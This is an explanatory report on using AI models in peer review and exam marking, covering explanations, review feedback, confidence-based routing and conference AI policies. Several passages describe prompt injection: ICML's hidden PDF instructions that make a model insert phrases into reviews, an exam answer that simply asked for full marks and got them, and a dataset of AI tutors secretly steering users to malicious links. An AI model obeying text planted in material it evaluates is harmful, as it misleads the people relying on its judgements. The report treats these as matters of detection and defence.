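An AI's explanation can make reviewers less likely to catch its mistakes, even though a bad reason should be easier to spot than a bad number. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answer, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The first version of their paper presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they revised the statistics, and the differences among the four kinds of help they had tested were no longer significant (*p* = 0.055). They also changed the title and now conclude that no single kind of help works best everywhere.

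A larger experiment involved work much closer to peer review. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the first round of a 2024 health equity competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They chose 48 of the 531 entries and had 228 screeners, 72 of them experts connected with MIT Solve, decide which should go on to the judges. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with the recommendation and a written explanation. An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry.

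An entry had to meet five criteria. Lane and colleagues classed three as objective (for example, whether a prototype existed) and two as subjective (for example, whether the entry was good enough to deserve a judge's time). The table shows how often screeners passed an entry for each GPT-4 recommendation. Screeners without AI did not see the recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without AI | Passed with recommendation | Passed with recommendation and explanation |
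|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The explanation made a difference only when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, where it made screeners about 12 points more likely to follow the recommendation. The effect was about the same for experts and non-experts. Screeners can check for themselves whether a prototype exists, so an explanation adds little there, but whether an entry is good enough is open to argument, and the explanation gave them an argument for failing it.

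Overall, screeners passed 68% of entries without AI, 62% with AI recommendations and 57% with explanations. The AI made them stricter, whereas ICLR's assisted reviewers were more lenient than their colleagues. Lane and colleagues had told GPT-4 to pass only entries that clearly met the criterion. A conference that shows reviewers a model's opinion should therefore expect some of the model's leniency or harshness to carry over into their ratings.

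The stricter screeners did not fail more entries at random. MIT Solve's judges separately scored all 48 entries, and the next table shows how much higher they scored the entries that screeners passed than those that screeners failed. This gap directly measures how well the screeners told good entries from bad.

| Judges' criterion | Gap without AI | Gap with recommendation | Gap with recommendation and explanation |
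|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The gaps were on average nearly twice as large with AI as without it. This is the best evidence so far that showing people a model's opinion can improve their ability to tell good work from bad. However, the analysis overstates the strength of this evidence by treating 3,002 screening decisions on only 48 entries as separate observations. It also compares assisted screeners with unassisted ones, so it shows that GPT-4 helped the screeners, but not whether they improved on GPT-4.

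Explanations made screeners more likely to follow the model's recommendations but no better at choosing. The gaps with and without explanations are too similar to tell apart. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, also reports no improvement in quality over recommendations alone. It warns that explanations may lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional ideas that have high potential. At a conference, a reviewer who likes an original paper might similarly turn against it after reading a model's fluent account of why it falls short.

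Screeners who examined entries more closely may have been less influenced by GPT-4. Lane and colleagues used mouse clicks to measure engagement. They report that when GPT-4 explained why an entry failed on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more overrode it more often. Their regression supports a weaker claim. Without AI, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of clicks was associated with a fall of 0.394 in the probability of passing such an entry. With explanations, the fall was 0.109 (0.394 − 0.285). So GPT-4's explanations had less influence on screeners who clicked more, but those screeners still did not pass more entries than the ones who clicked less. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of attention, because failing an entry required an extra step to select the reason.

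In interviews afterwards, several screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Lane and colleagues think this could encourage critical thinking on subjective criteria, but note that it would take more time and effort. Given the heart-sound study, changing the order probably would not be enough by itself.

### Commenting on the reviewer's own draft

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* describes a 2025 trial at ICLR in which the model was kept from judging the papers. It received each paper and the text of its reviews but not the reviewers' scores, and it was not asked for new criticisms. It looked for review comments that were vague, rude or already answered in the paper. If a reviewer had written only that a paper was "not novel", for example, it could prompt the reviewer to name the earlier work they had in mind.

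The organisers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after an eligible review came in, two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 each drafted suggestions. Other copies merged the drafts, removed mistakes and trivial points, and formatted the result. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that was unhelpful or merely repeated the review. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, or roughly $10,000 for the trial. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and authors and area chairs never saw it.

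Only 9.4% of reviewers in the control group revised their reviews, compared with 26.6% of those who received feedback. This comparison slightly overstates the feedback's effect, because the system skipped 2,692 reviews that were already well written. Of all the reviews assigned to receive feedback, at least 22.4% changed, which is still 13 points more than in the control group. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback lengthened their reviews by 80 words on average.

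The longer reviews were probably also better. Zou and Thakkar report in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that machine-learning researchers who did not know which version was which judged the review better after feedback in 89% of cases. Authors' replies to reviewers in the feedback group were also 48 words longer on average, and those reviewers wrote more in return.

None of this shows that reviewers became better at telling good work from bad. Reviewers in the feedback group were more likely to change their scores after the authors replied. Clearer criticism may have led to better-informed ratings, or the extra changes may simply have made scores more generous, since Arbuzov and colleagues found that nearly all changes to ratings at ICLR 2025 were increases. Zou and Thakkar found no significant difference in acceptance outcomes between the two groups, but that doesn't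 settle whether selection improved, because a conference can accept the same share of papers while choosing them better or worse.

For a more direct test, researchers could use the trial's design to check whether reviewers' final ratings of the same paper agree more closely when all of its reviews were eligible for feedback than when none were. No change in agreement would be a bad sign, but closer agreement would not prove that the ratings were more accurate, since discussion can also pull reviewers towards a shared mistake.

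Comments like these may not change many verdicts. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had taken part. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted feedback that challenged their judgement. One had criticised a paper for testing its method on a single, unpopular family of models. The system called this comment helpful and advised the reviewer to also ask the authors why they had chosen that family. That makes the comment more useful to the authors but leaves the reviewer's opinion of the paper unchanged. The feedback most likely to correct a wrong rating would be that the criticism was mistaken, which reviewers seem least willing to accept.

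### Matching the option to the task

The options in the table can be combined. For example, a conference could ask for a first rating, then show evidence without a verdict, and finally have a model comment on the wording of the review.

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's opinion first | Cardiologists read scans faster with AI | Physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's view first | Screening large numbers of items with a model that has already done well in tests |
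| Reviewer rates first | Leaves an independent rating on record; physicians' first answers held up while the AI failed | Did not improve final answers in the heart-sound study; takes longer | Ratings that decide acceptance, provided the conference keeps the first rating |
| Warning on particular suggestions | Raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points | Other models may share the error and approve it | Tasks where the checking models have caught the main model's errors in tests |
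| Verdict alone | Screeners' choices matched judges' scores better than without AI | Passes on the model's harshness or leniency; gives the reviewer nothing to check | A quick first sift, with a later stage to catch mistakes |
| Verdict with explanation | Helped fact-checkers most when the AI was right | Hurt them most when it was wrong; made screeners more compliant but no better at choosing | Objective criteria that the reviewer can check in the text |
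| Evidence without a verdict | Helped fact-checkers when the AI was right, with no measurable harm when it was wrong | The benefit disappeared once people had practised | Factual claims, and reviewers who are new to the task |
| Comments on the reviewer's draft | Made ICLR reviews clearer and more specific for about 50 cents each | No evidence of better ratings; reviewers resisted challenges to their judgement | Improving the feedback that authors receive |

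## Choosing which items a person should judge

All the options in that table have a person review every item. A university with thousands of exam answers may not have the staff for this, and a conference may want to keep its spare reviewers for the papers that most need them. Both could use routing, a rule for deciding which items a person judges and which the model handles alone.

If people take over a share *r* of the items, overall accuracy changes by

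*r* × (people's accuracy on those items − the model's accuracy on those items).

For human review to help, the rule has to find items that the model gets wrong and that people judge better. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people did better on these items by about 11 points, which is why combining the two sets of verdicts helped.

### From a confidence score to a rule

Most routing rules start from the model's confidence in each judgement. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to obtain it. One is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to run the model five times and count how many runs give the same verdict. The third is to read the probability it assigned to the word "yes" or "no" in its verdict.

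The next step is calibration. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the judgements made with 80% confidence are right. To measure the mismatch, testers sort judgements into groups with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of judgements in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|.

Raw confidence is often useless without correction. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, report that models trained for marking gave confidence scores near 0.99 even when they were wrong. Their correction uses ℓ(*g*), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each possible mark *g*, and divides it by a number *T*, the temperature:

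confidence in *g* = exp(ℓ(*g*)/*T*) / Σ exp(ℓ(*h*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over all the possible marks *h*. Suppose there are three possible marks, and the second and third have log-probabilities 5 and 6 below the first. With *T* at 1, the confidence in the first mark is 0.99. With *T* at 2 it is 0.88, and the first mark is still the favourite. The value of *T* comes from answers that teachers have already marked.

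The last step is to set a threshold, again using items with known answers. Under a one-threshold rule, the model's judgement stands if its confidence is at least τ, and otherwise a person decides. Under a two-threshold rule, the person's answer replaces the model's only if the model's confidence is below one threshold and the person's is above another. The second rule requires no more labour, since people still need to see only the items on which the model is unsure.

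Where to put the threshold depends on the aim. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system whose threshold balanced accepting correct marks against catching wrong ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the user choose a maximum error rate, then sets the threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts very probably stays below it. When unsure, the model searches the web before setting any case aside for a person. The study included no human reviewers, so it is unknown how well they would have judged those cases.

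Even well-calibrated confidence scores may not show which judgements a person should check. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same whether a judgement is right or wrong. The scores also need discrimination, meaning they tend to be higher for right judgements than for wrong ones. Testers can measure this with an AUC that compares right and wrong judgements instead of good and weak papers.

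Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on three sets of science answers. The average AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.66, depending on the set of answers, model size and the kind of confidence used. If a school wanted at most 10% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong, it could on average have used the larger models' self-reported confidence to accept 31% of their verdicts in one set, 17% in another and 4% in the third.

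### Routing 180 exam answers

Raikote and colleagues later built a marking system on this method and tried it on a 2025 data-mining exam at Stockholm University. In *CHiLLER* (2026), they report its results on 180 answers not used in training. They fixed the threshold at 0.50 before the test and counted an error as large if the mark differed from the teacher's by at least two points.

| Threshold | Marks accepted | Accepted marks that matched the teacher's | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors sent to the teacher |
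|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 74.4% | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| 0.45 | 161 | 78.9% | 19 | 8 of 12 |
| 0.50 | 151 | 82.1% | 29 | 9 of 12 |
| 0.60 | 127 | 86.6% | 53 | 11 of 12 |

A teacher who picked 29 answers at random would have found about two of the large errors on average, so the confidence scores clearly helped. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 gives the teacher 24 more answers to mark but catches only two more large errors. At 0.50, three students' answers keep a badly wrong mark.

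The system saved the teacher from marking only 151 of the exam's 976 answers, or 15%, because it used the teacher's marks on 796 of them for training and calibration before it marked the other 180. The saving would probably be greater on a larger exam. Having the teacher mark none of the new answers is risky, because when Raikote and colleagues calibrated the system on earlier years of the same course, it was overconfident on the new exam.

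The test also always counts the teacher's marks as correct. In real use, the teacher sees the system's mark for each uncertain answer. The Greek teachers only partly corrected a wrong 5, which suggests that some errors would survive human review.

Sending doubtful scores to people is an old idea in educational testing. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) traces it to the Intelligent Essay Assessor, an early marking program, and cites later work in which this routing removed every serious error from about half of the test answers. In their first study, Raikote and colleagues could automate 35% to 65% of the marking on three sets of answers while keeping close agreement with human markers. Short answers with a marking scheme are a favourable case, though, because teachers clearly know more than the model about what the course required.

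### Nine kinds of task and a gain of 0.4 points

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, published in May 2026, Xu and colleagues ran a broader test and got a much less encouraging result. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, understanding long texts and spotting deception by an AI assistant. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence. Three to five of the 420 people recruited through Prolific also answered each question, and could search the web.

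Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of the routing test because the model was right on 98.3% of it. They calibrated confidence and set thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions, then tested the rules on the other 952.

| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 68.9% |
| Majority of the people | 49.9% |
| One-threshold rule | 69.2% |
| Two-threshold rule | 69.3% |

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A rule that always chose the right answer when either had it would therefore have raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 77.8%. The actual gain was 0.4 of those 8.9 points, a net gain of about four right answers on 952 questions. The study had almost no chance of distinguishing so small an effect from luck.

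Xu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the model's confidence, which was often similar for right and wrong answers. On the three deception datasets, confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.50, so using it to choose questions was no better than choosing at random. Recalibration cannot fix this, just as rescaling cannot make an uninformative rating reflect quality.

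Across all the tasks, however, the best confidence measure had an AUC of about 0.8, better than anything Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found. Some of that may come from telling hard datasets from easy ones, which is little help when a rule sets a separate threshold for each kind of task. But people's own accuracy was probably a bigger obstacle. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the majority of the people were right 35.2% of the time. These questions were hard for people too, so handing all of them over would have made the results slightly worse.

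People's answers could still have improved accuracy on those 122 questions. A perfect choice between the person's answer and the model's would have been right 53.3% of the time. The best rule used the person's answer only when the person was also more confident than the model. It was right 41.8% of the time, although with so few questions the improvement could be chance.

The kind of question may be a better guide than the model's confidence. In one fact-checking dataset, all 12 questions that people got right and the model got wrong needed only a single search. In a dataset where an AI tutor secretly had another goal, people noticed social manipulation of the user, while the model detected technical threats such as suspicious links. A conference could look for similar patterns in past reviews. For example, if reviewers tend to be right about originality when they disagree with the model,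 they could judge originality on every paper, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Helping people with the uncertain questions

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people answer more accurately when the model was unsure. In one version, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions it had got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

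The gain from the suggestions looks smaller when several people judge each question. The majority was right on 38.5% of the questions with the suggestions and 35.2% without them. A group could apparently get much of the same benefit by voting.

In the other version, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered the ones it was confident about. People answered the rest, and the model combined the answers. The results varied widely and came from small numbers of questions.

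| Type of question | Right without help | Right when split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking by search | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Long stories | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Graduate-level science | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Deception by an AI | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Splitting an item into parts worked best when the parts could be looked up separately. The improvement on long stories is little evidence about people, because the model answered nearly all the parts itself and did no better than it had alone.

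For detecting deception, the paper's introduction describes the effect as zero, but its appendix shows that accuracy fell to zero. The model had divided up the subject of each conversation instead of the question it was supposed to answer. In one case, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten parts about weeds, plants and cats, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A peer-review system could fail in the same way if it divided a paper into checks on the data, code and citations but never checked whether the results support the conclusion.

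The people in this study were not specialists, and expert reviewers would have more to add, particularly on the science questions. GPT-5-mini is also far from the best model now available, and a stronger one would make fewer errors for reviewers to correct.

### Selective checking of a chemistry exam

Items can be routed to a person by criteria other than confidence. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini marked 13,616 exam answers from 296 students at ETH Zurich. Teaching assistants marked the same exams separately, and only their marks counted. Cvengros and Kortemeyer then worked out what would have happened if the university had accepted some of the AI's marks and sent the rest to the teaching assistants.

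The simplest filter accepted the AI's high marks and sent its low ones to a person, because earlier work had suggested that AI is more likely to mark a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

| AI marks accepted | Share of answers | Accepted marks that were too low | Accepted marks that were too high | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 24% | 14% | −0.08 |
| Half marks or more | 47% | 11% | 25% | +0.08 |
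| Full marks only | 27% | 0% | 20% | +0.12 |

This protects students from harsh marking, completely so at the strictest setting, because full marks cannot be too low. But it does nothing about generous marks. If the university accepted half marks or more, about 12% of all answers would keep a mark that was too high. Cvengros and Kortemeyer give the example of a student who received full marks for a chemical equation with the wrong charges. They point out that students seldom complain about undeserved points, so an appeals process would not find these errors either.

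Another filter compared each AI mark with a statistical prediction based on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and sent surprising marks to a person. With a tolerance of half the available marks, it accepted 85% of the answers. The filter would not flag a strong student's wrong answer that the AI had marked as right. In peer review, a similar filter based on authors' past success would accept inflated ratings for well-known authors.

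Neither filter made the accepted marks much more likely to match the assistants' exactly. The marks matched 64% of the time with no filter, 65% with the filter that accepted half marks or more, and 64% with the statistical filter. Students' total marks agreed more closely after filtering, but that comparison makes filtering look better than it is, because students with more accepted answers get higher totals from both the AI and the assistants, whether or not the AI marked those answers well.

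Sorting by type of question was more promising. The AI's marks matched the assistants' on 80% of long written answers and 33% of graphs, so a university could have people mark the graphs.

Checking half the answers by hand would have cut the cost of marking from about $2,250 to $1,225. Scanning the exams cost another $1,400, but senior staff did it, and many departments already scan their exams.

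### Models whose confidence tracks their accuracy

Confidence can be informative even when the judgement is about quality. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained small models on summaries of research ideas, each labelled with the standing of the journal that published it. The models then sorted new ideas into four tiers. The best model in each of eight fields was right 55.0% to 85.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

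In every field, the trained models were more confident when they were right. On the 10% of ideas where they were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.5, without this training, was right 32.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.626. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 95%. The ability to distinguish safe judgements from guesses seems to have come from training on past outcomes rather than from general capability.

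Gong and colleagues propose letting the model judge the ideas on which it has high confidence and sending the rest to reviewers. They did not test whether reviewers would do better on the rest, and their results for management research give reason to doubt it. The best trained model was right on 59.2% of the management ideas. Even if it had been right on all of its most confident tenth, it would have been right on about 55% of the others. The majority verdict of expert editors and board members was right on 41.6% of the ideas on which they reached a clear verdict. Unless the experts are much more accurate on the model's low-confidence ideas than they were overall, sending them those ideas would lower the measured accuracy.

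A perfect choice between the two verdicts would have reached 77.5%, so the experts knew things the models didn't. But the experts were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence would have been of little use to a two-threshold rule.

The measure favours the trained models, because they learned to predict journal standing while the experts were judging ideas. A journal's standing is also an imperfect sign of quality. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned the journals' bias towards safe, incremental work. If so, a model could be confident but wrong about an unusual idea, and routing would keep that idea from the people most likely to appreciate it.

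### Why compressed ratings are hard to route

In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 placed 87% of the management ideas in a single tier. An evaluator that barely separates the items is difficult to use, and it is also difficult to choose which of its judgments a person should check. A model that gives every paper a 6 will do the same on a second run, so agreement between runs makes it look perfectly confident even though it hasn't told the papers apart. The AI markers in OpRaise's essay study, whose marks barely changed from run to run, showed a milder form of this problem.

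Confidence scores also often cluster in a narrow range. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran a model five times and found that all five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts. With the other two methods, 86% of the scores were above 0.8. A school that measured confidence by agreement between runs could send people the 10.5% of verdicts with some disagreement, or all of them. If it had the staff to check 30%, it could not use the scores to choose the rest. A threshold of 0.5 would have sent people nothing, because at least three of the five runs always agree, so the lowest possible score is 0.6.

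Filtering by score fails too. If every paper gets a 6, reviewers would see none of them if they checked ratings below 5, and all of them if they checked ratings below 7.

The probabilities the model gives to ratings it didn't choose may still be useful. Suppose it gives two papers a 6 with 90% confidence, but puts the remaining 10% on a 3 for one paper and on an 8 for the other. A confidence threshold treats the papers alike, but their probability-weighted average ratings are 5.7 and 6.2. A conference could use this difference to decide which papers to examine first, if it had checked on past papers that such differences correspond to differences in quality.

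Sending people only the items a model is unsure about may work particularly poorly in peer review because there is no answer key. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a system that passes uncertain cases to a stronger model instead of a person. Every model judge in the test was close to guessing when judging prose without a reference answer, but was still confident. If a judge is seldom uncertain, such a system will pass on few of its mistakes.

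### Why some confident judgements must go to people too

If a model is confident in a wrong mark, a confidence threshold won't send the answer to a human reviewer, so nobody corrects the mark or learns that the threshold is too low. In the Stockholm exam, this would have happened with three of the 12 large errors. The researchers know about these three only because a teacher had marked all 180 answers for the study.

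Authors and students can also exploit the system's confidence. Raikote and colleagues tried an answer that just asked for full marks, and a version of their system with too little training on the course gave it full marks with maximum confidence. A paper with a similar instruction hidden in its text would pass any confidence threshold.

A conference or university therefore needs to send people a random sample of the accepted items, as well as the items on which the model is unsure. In the Stockholm exam, the model's mark matched the teacher's on 34.5% of the answers it sent to the teacher and 82.1% of those it kept. A teacher who saw only the first group would think the system much worse than it was, and would not know how many errors it had made in the second.

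The sample also provides data for recalibration. After each exam, the procedure in *CHiL(L)Grader* adjusts the temperature using the answers whose marks it accepted. This was possible in the study because the test data included human marks for those answers. In real use, no teacher would have marked them, so the system would have to treat its own marks as correct. Even a small random sample would provide some independent human marks for comparison.

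Checking a small sample is more useful for measuring errors than for removing them. If the teacher in Stockholm had checked 15 of the 151 accepted marks at random, the teacher would have had only about a 27% chance of finding any of the three large errors. When 2% of accepted marks are badly wrong, a reviewer needs about 150 checks to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The teacher of a single course may need to pool checks from several exams before knowing whether to raise the threshold, whereas a large conference could collect enough in one review cycle.

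The sample can be uneven. A university might check more of the marks just above the pass mark, where an error changes the outcome. It can still estimate the overall error rate if it records each item's chance of selection and gives more weight to items that were less likely to be selected. But every accepted item must have some chance of selection, including those with maximum confidence.

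## Rules and checks that keep human review working

Checking a random sample of a model's marks achieves little if the checkers simply approve them. Conferences have made rules about what a model may do, to keep reviewers using their own judgement. For 2026, ICML, ICLR and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) each took a different approach.

| | ICML 2026 | AAAI-26 | ICLR 2026 |
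|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the score | Human reviewers | Human reviewers | Human reviewers |
| What the model may do | Nothing under Policy A; explain the paper, find related work and polish the review under Policy B | Write one labelled review without a score; summarise the discussion | Help with a review, if the reviewer discloses it and answers for the content |
| Main check | Hidden phrases in the papers | Inspection of the AI reviews | Two text detectors, then the area chair's opinion |
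| Published results | 795 reviews flagged, 497 papers rejected | Survey with 5,834 responses | Description of the process, with no count of penalties |

### Two policies at ICML

ICML banned reviewers under Policy A from using language models. Under Policy B, reviewers could not ask a model to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors. ICML also banned area chairs from using generative AI.

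Authors chose whether to require Policy A for their paper or allow Policy B. Papers that required A had only reviewers working under A, while papers that allowed B had a mix of reviewers working under A and B. Reviewers who preferred A always worked under it, but those who preferred B might have to follow A. Anyone whose own paper required A had to be willing to review under it.

Sharma and colleagues object that this matching could lead the conference to accept more weak papers written with a model's help, because reviewers who use a model are lenient towards weak papers. They say ICML asked authors to declare their own use of language models, but it asked only how authors wanted their papers reviewed. The objection still has some merit, because authors who write with a model may be more willing to allow Policy B, and those with weak papers may hope for a more lenient reviewer.

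The ICLR results indicate how much this could matter. If two of a weak paper's four reviewers use a model and each scores it 0.45 points higher than they otherwise would, its average rises by about 0.2. An equally weak paper whose authors required Policy A gets no such increase, although both papers compete for the same places. Under a single permissive policy, assisted reviews would be more common, but authors could not seek them out.

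ICML's organisers wanted to respect authors who object to having their papers fed to a model without driving away reviewers who rely on one. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report two surveys of past reviewers. In the second, about 40% strongly preferred a ban on using models when they review, and about 30% strongly preferred Policy B. About half would require a ban for reviews of their own papers. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points even if those who replied were typical. The surveys also suggested that about 40% of reviewers would be hampered without a model's help in writing reviews, and might stop reviewing.

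ICML also planned to address leniency by using its random assignment of reviewers to compensate for any systematic difference in scores between the two policies. Kim and colleagues found almost no average difference. If a future conference finds one, subtracting the same amount from every Policy B score could unfairly lower the scores of good papers, because the leniency at ICLR was concentrated on weak ones.

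To find reviews that broke the ban, ICML hid text in each paper's PDF that a person would not see but that instructed a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the organisers drew each pair at random from 170,000 phrases, giving more than 14 billion possible pairs. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

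The flagged reviews came from 506 reviewers, 398 of whom were reviewing on behalf of their own submissions. ICML rejected those submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews, so some area chairs had to look for replacements.

The method produces few false accusations but misses many breaches. Models sometimes failed to follow the hidden instruction, and the trick was public knowledge for nearly all of the review period. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, whereas the hidden phrases exposed only about 1% of all reviews. The phrases also cannot expose a reviewer who asks a model for its verdict and then writes a matching review without copying any text, even though the reviewer's own judgement is what ICML most wanted to protect.

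### A separate AI review at AAAI

AAAI gave an AI model an official role in peer review, but announced that it would not replace any reviewer, score papers or make decisions (AAAI, 2025). Each of the 22,977 papers in the full review phase received one AI review and at least two human ones. The AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper.

Labelling an AI review tells everyone which opinions came from the model. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), authors could reply to the AI review as they would to any other. The system did not revise its review after these replies, so the human reviewers had to decide whether the authors were right. Senior committee members were responsible for excluding harmful content. These checks covered the official AI review and would not reveal a reviewer who privately used another model.

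In the survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Those judgements matter a great deal when a conference ranks papers, so leaving the scores to people was probably wise.

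*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* also reports that only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The true share could be higher, because people may understate such influence, as Anthropic's trial suggested. The survey also cannot show whether the AI reviews led AAAI to choose better papers, because every paper in the full review phase had an AI review and there was no comparison group.

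### Disclosure at ICLR

ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a model and held them responsible for false statements it produced. A reviewer who had a model write the whole review risked breaking the code of ethics, particularly if this exposed a confidential paper. Authors can write text into a submission to sway a model reviewer, which ICLR treats as attempted collusion.

In November 2025, after complaints about poor reviews, ICLR said that offending reviewers could have their own papers rejected. It then ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely model-written. Area chairs were to consider these flags when reporting low-quality reviews. ICLR says it will remove from its pool any reviewers who are reported repeatedly.

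ICML punished reviewers for breaking a promise, whatever the quality of their reviews. ICLR did not want to penalise someone who had used a model but judged the paper reasonably. ICLR's approach is fairer to a careful reviewer who needs help with English, but it depends on area chairs recognising a bad review. An invented reference is easy to prove, but a fluent, polite review that gives a weak paper a 6 may look acceptable to an area chair who hasn't read the paper.

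ICLR's 2027 *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review to also submit their original assessment, written without AI, and their exchanges with the model. Senior area chairs and programme chairs can see these, but authors cannot. If the original assessment includes a rating, ICLR will have the first judgement, the model's suggestion and the final judgement, which its earlier records lacked.

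Reviewers who conceal their use of a model leave no record for ICLR to check. Those who disclose it may be reluctant to change their minds, because ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between the original assessment and the final review as misrepresentation. But a reviewer who learns from the model that a proof is wrong should change the rating. If reviewers briefly explained any change, ICLR could distinguish such a correction from copying.

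NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that doesn't rely on reviewers to disclose whether they used a model. For each paper, it randomly assigns a volunteer reviewer to work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. The review site logs all of the reviewer's questions and the model's answers. The same person can review different papers under different conditions, so the results depend less on which reviewers like using models. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. NeurIPS would also need to compare the reviewers' ratings with an independent standard to find out whether they separate good papers from bad.

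### Universities and the expert's opinion

Ofqual (2026), which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, does not allow AI to be the only means of deciding a student's mark. These rules do not cover university degrees, but universities have a legal reason to keep an expert involved.

Students in England and Wales can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. By law it cannot consider matters of academic judgement, which it defines as those where an academic expert's opinion is essential, but it can examine how the university arrived at a mark. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that AI marking could therefore weaken a university's defence. A student who cannot complain that an essay deserved a higher mark can still complain that no expert formed an opinion of it.

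This is a commentator's reading of the rules, not a ruling. In a 2025 case, an MBA student said AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The adjudicator reasonably gave more weight to the marker's account than to a detection tool's result. That account would be less convincing if the university's normal procedure began with a mark from an AI model.

Many universities propose to have an academic approve the AI's mark. Wonkhe quotes a warning from Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* that this may lead to anchoring and "uncritical human review". Ofqual notes that having the person and the AI mark separately, in parallel, avoids anchoring. It also points out that a person who properly reviews every response saves no time.

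In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) gives the example of an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each. That is 75,000 words of reading and 10,000 of writing. A model that drafts the feedback can save the instructor the writing, which is useful because writing is slow. But an instructor who also stops reading the essays to save more time has no independent opinion to compare with the model's. Copeland worries that students would then lose access to the expertise they came for, and might trust their marks less.

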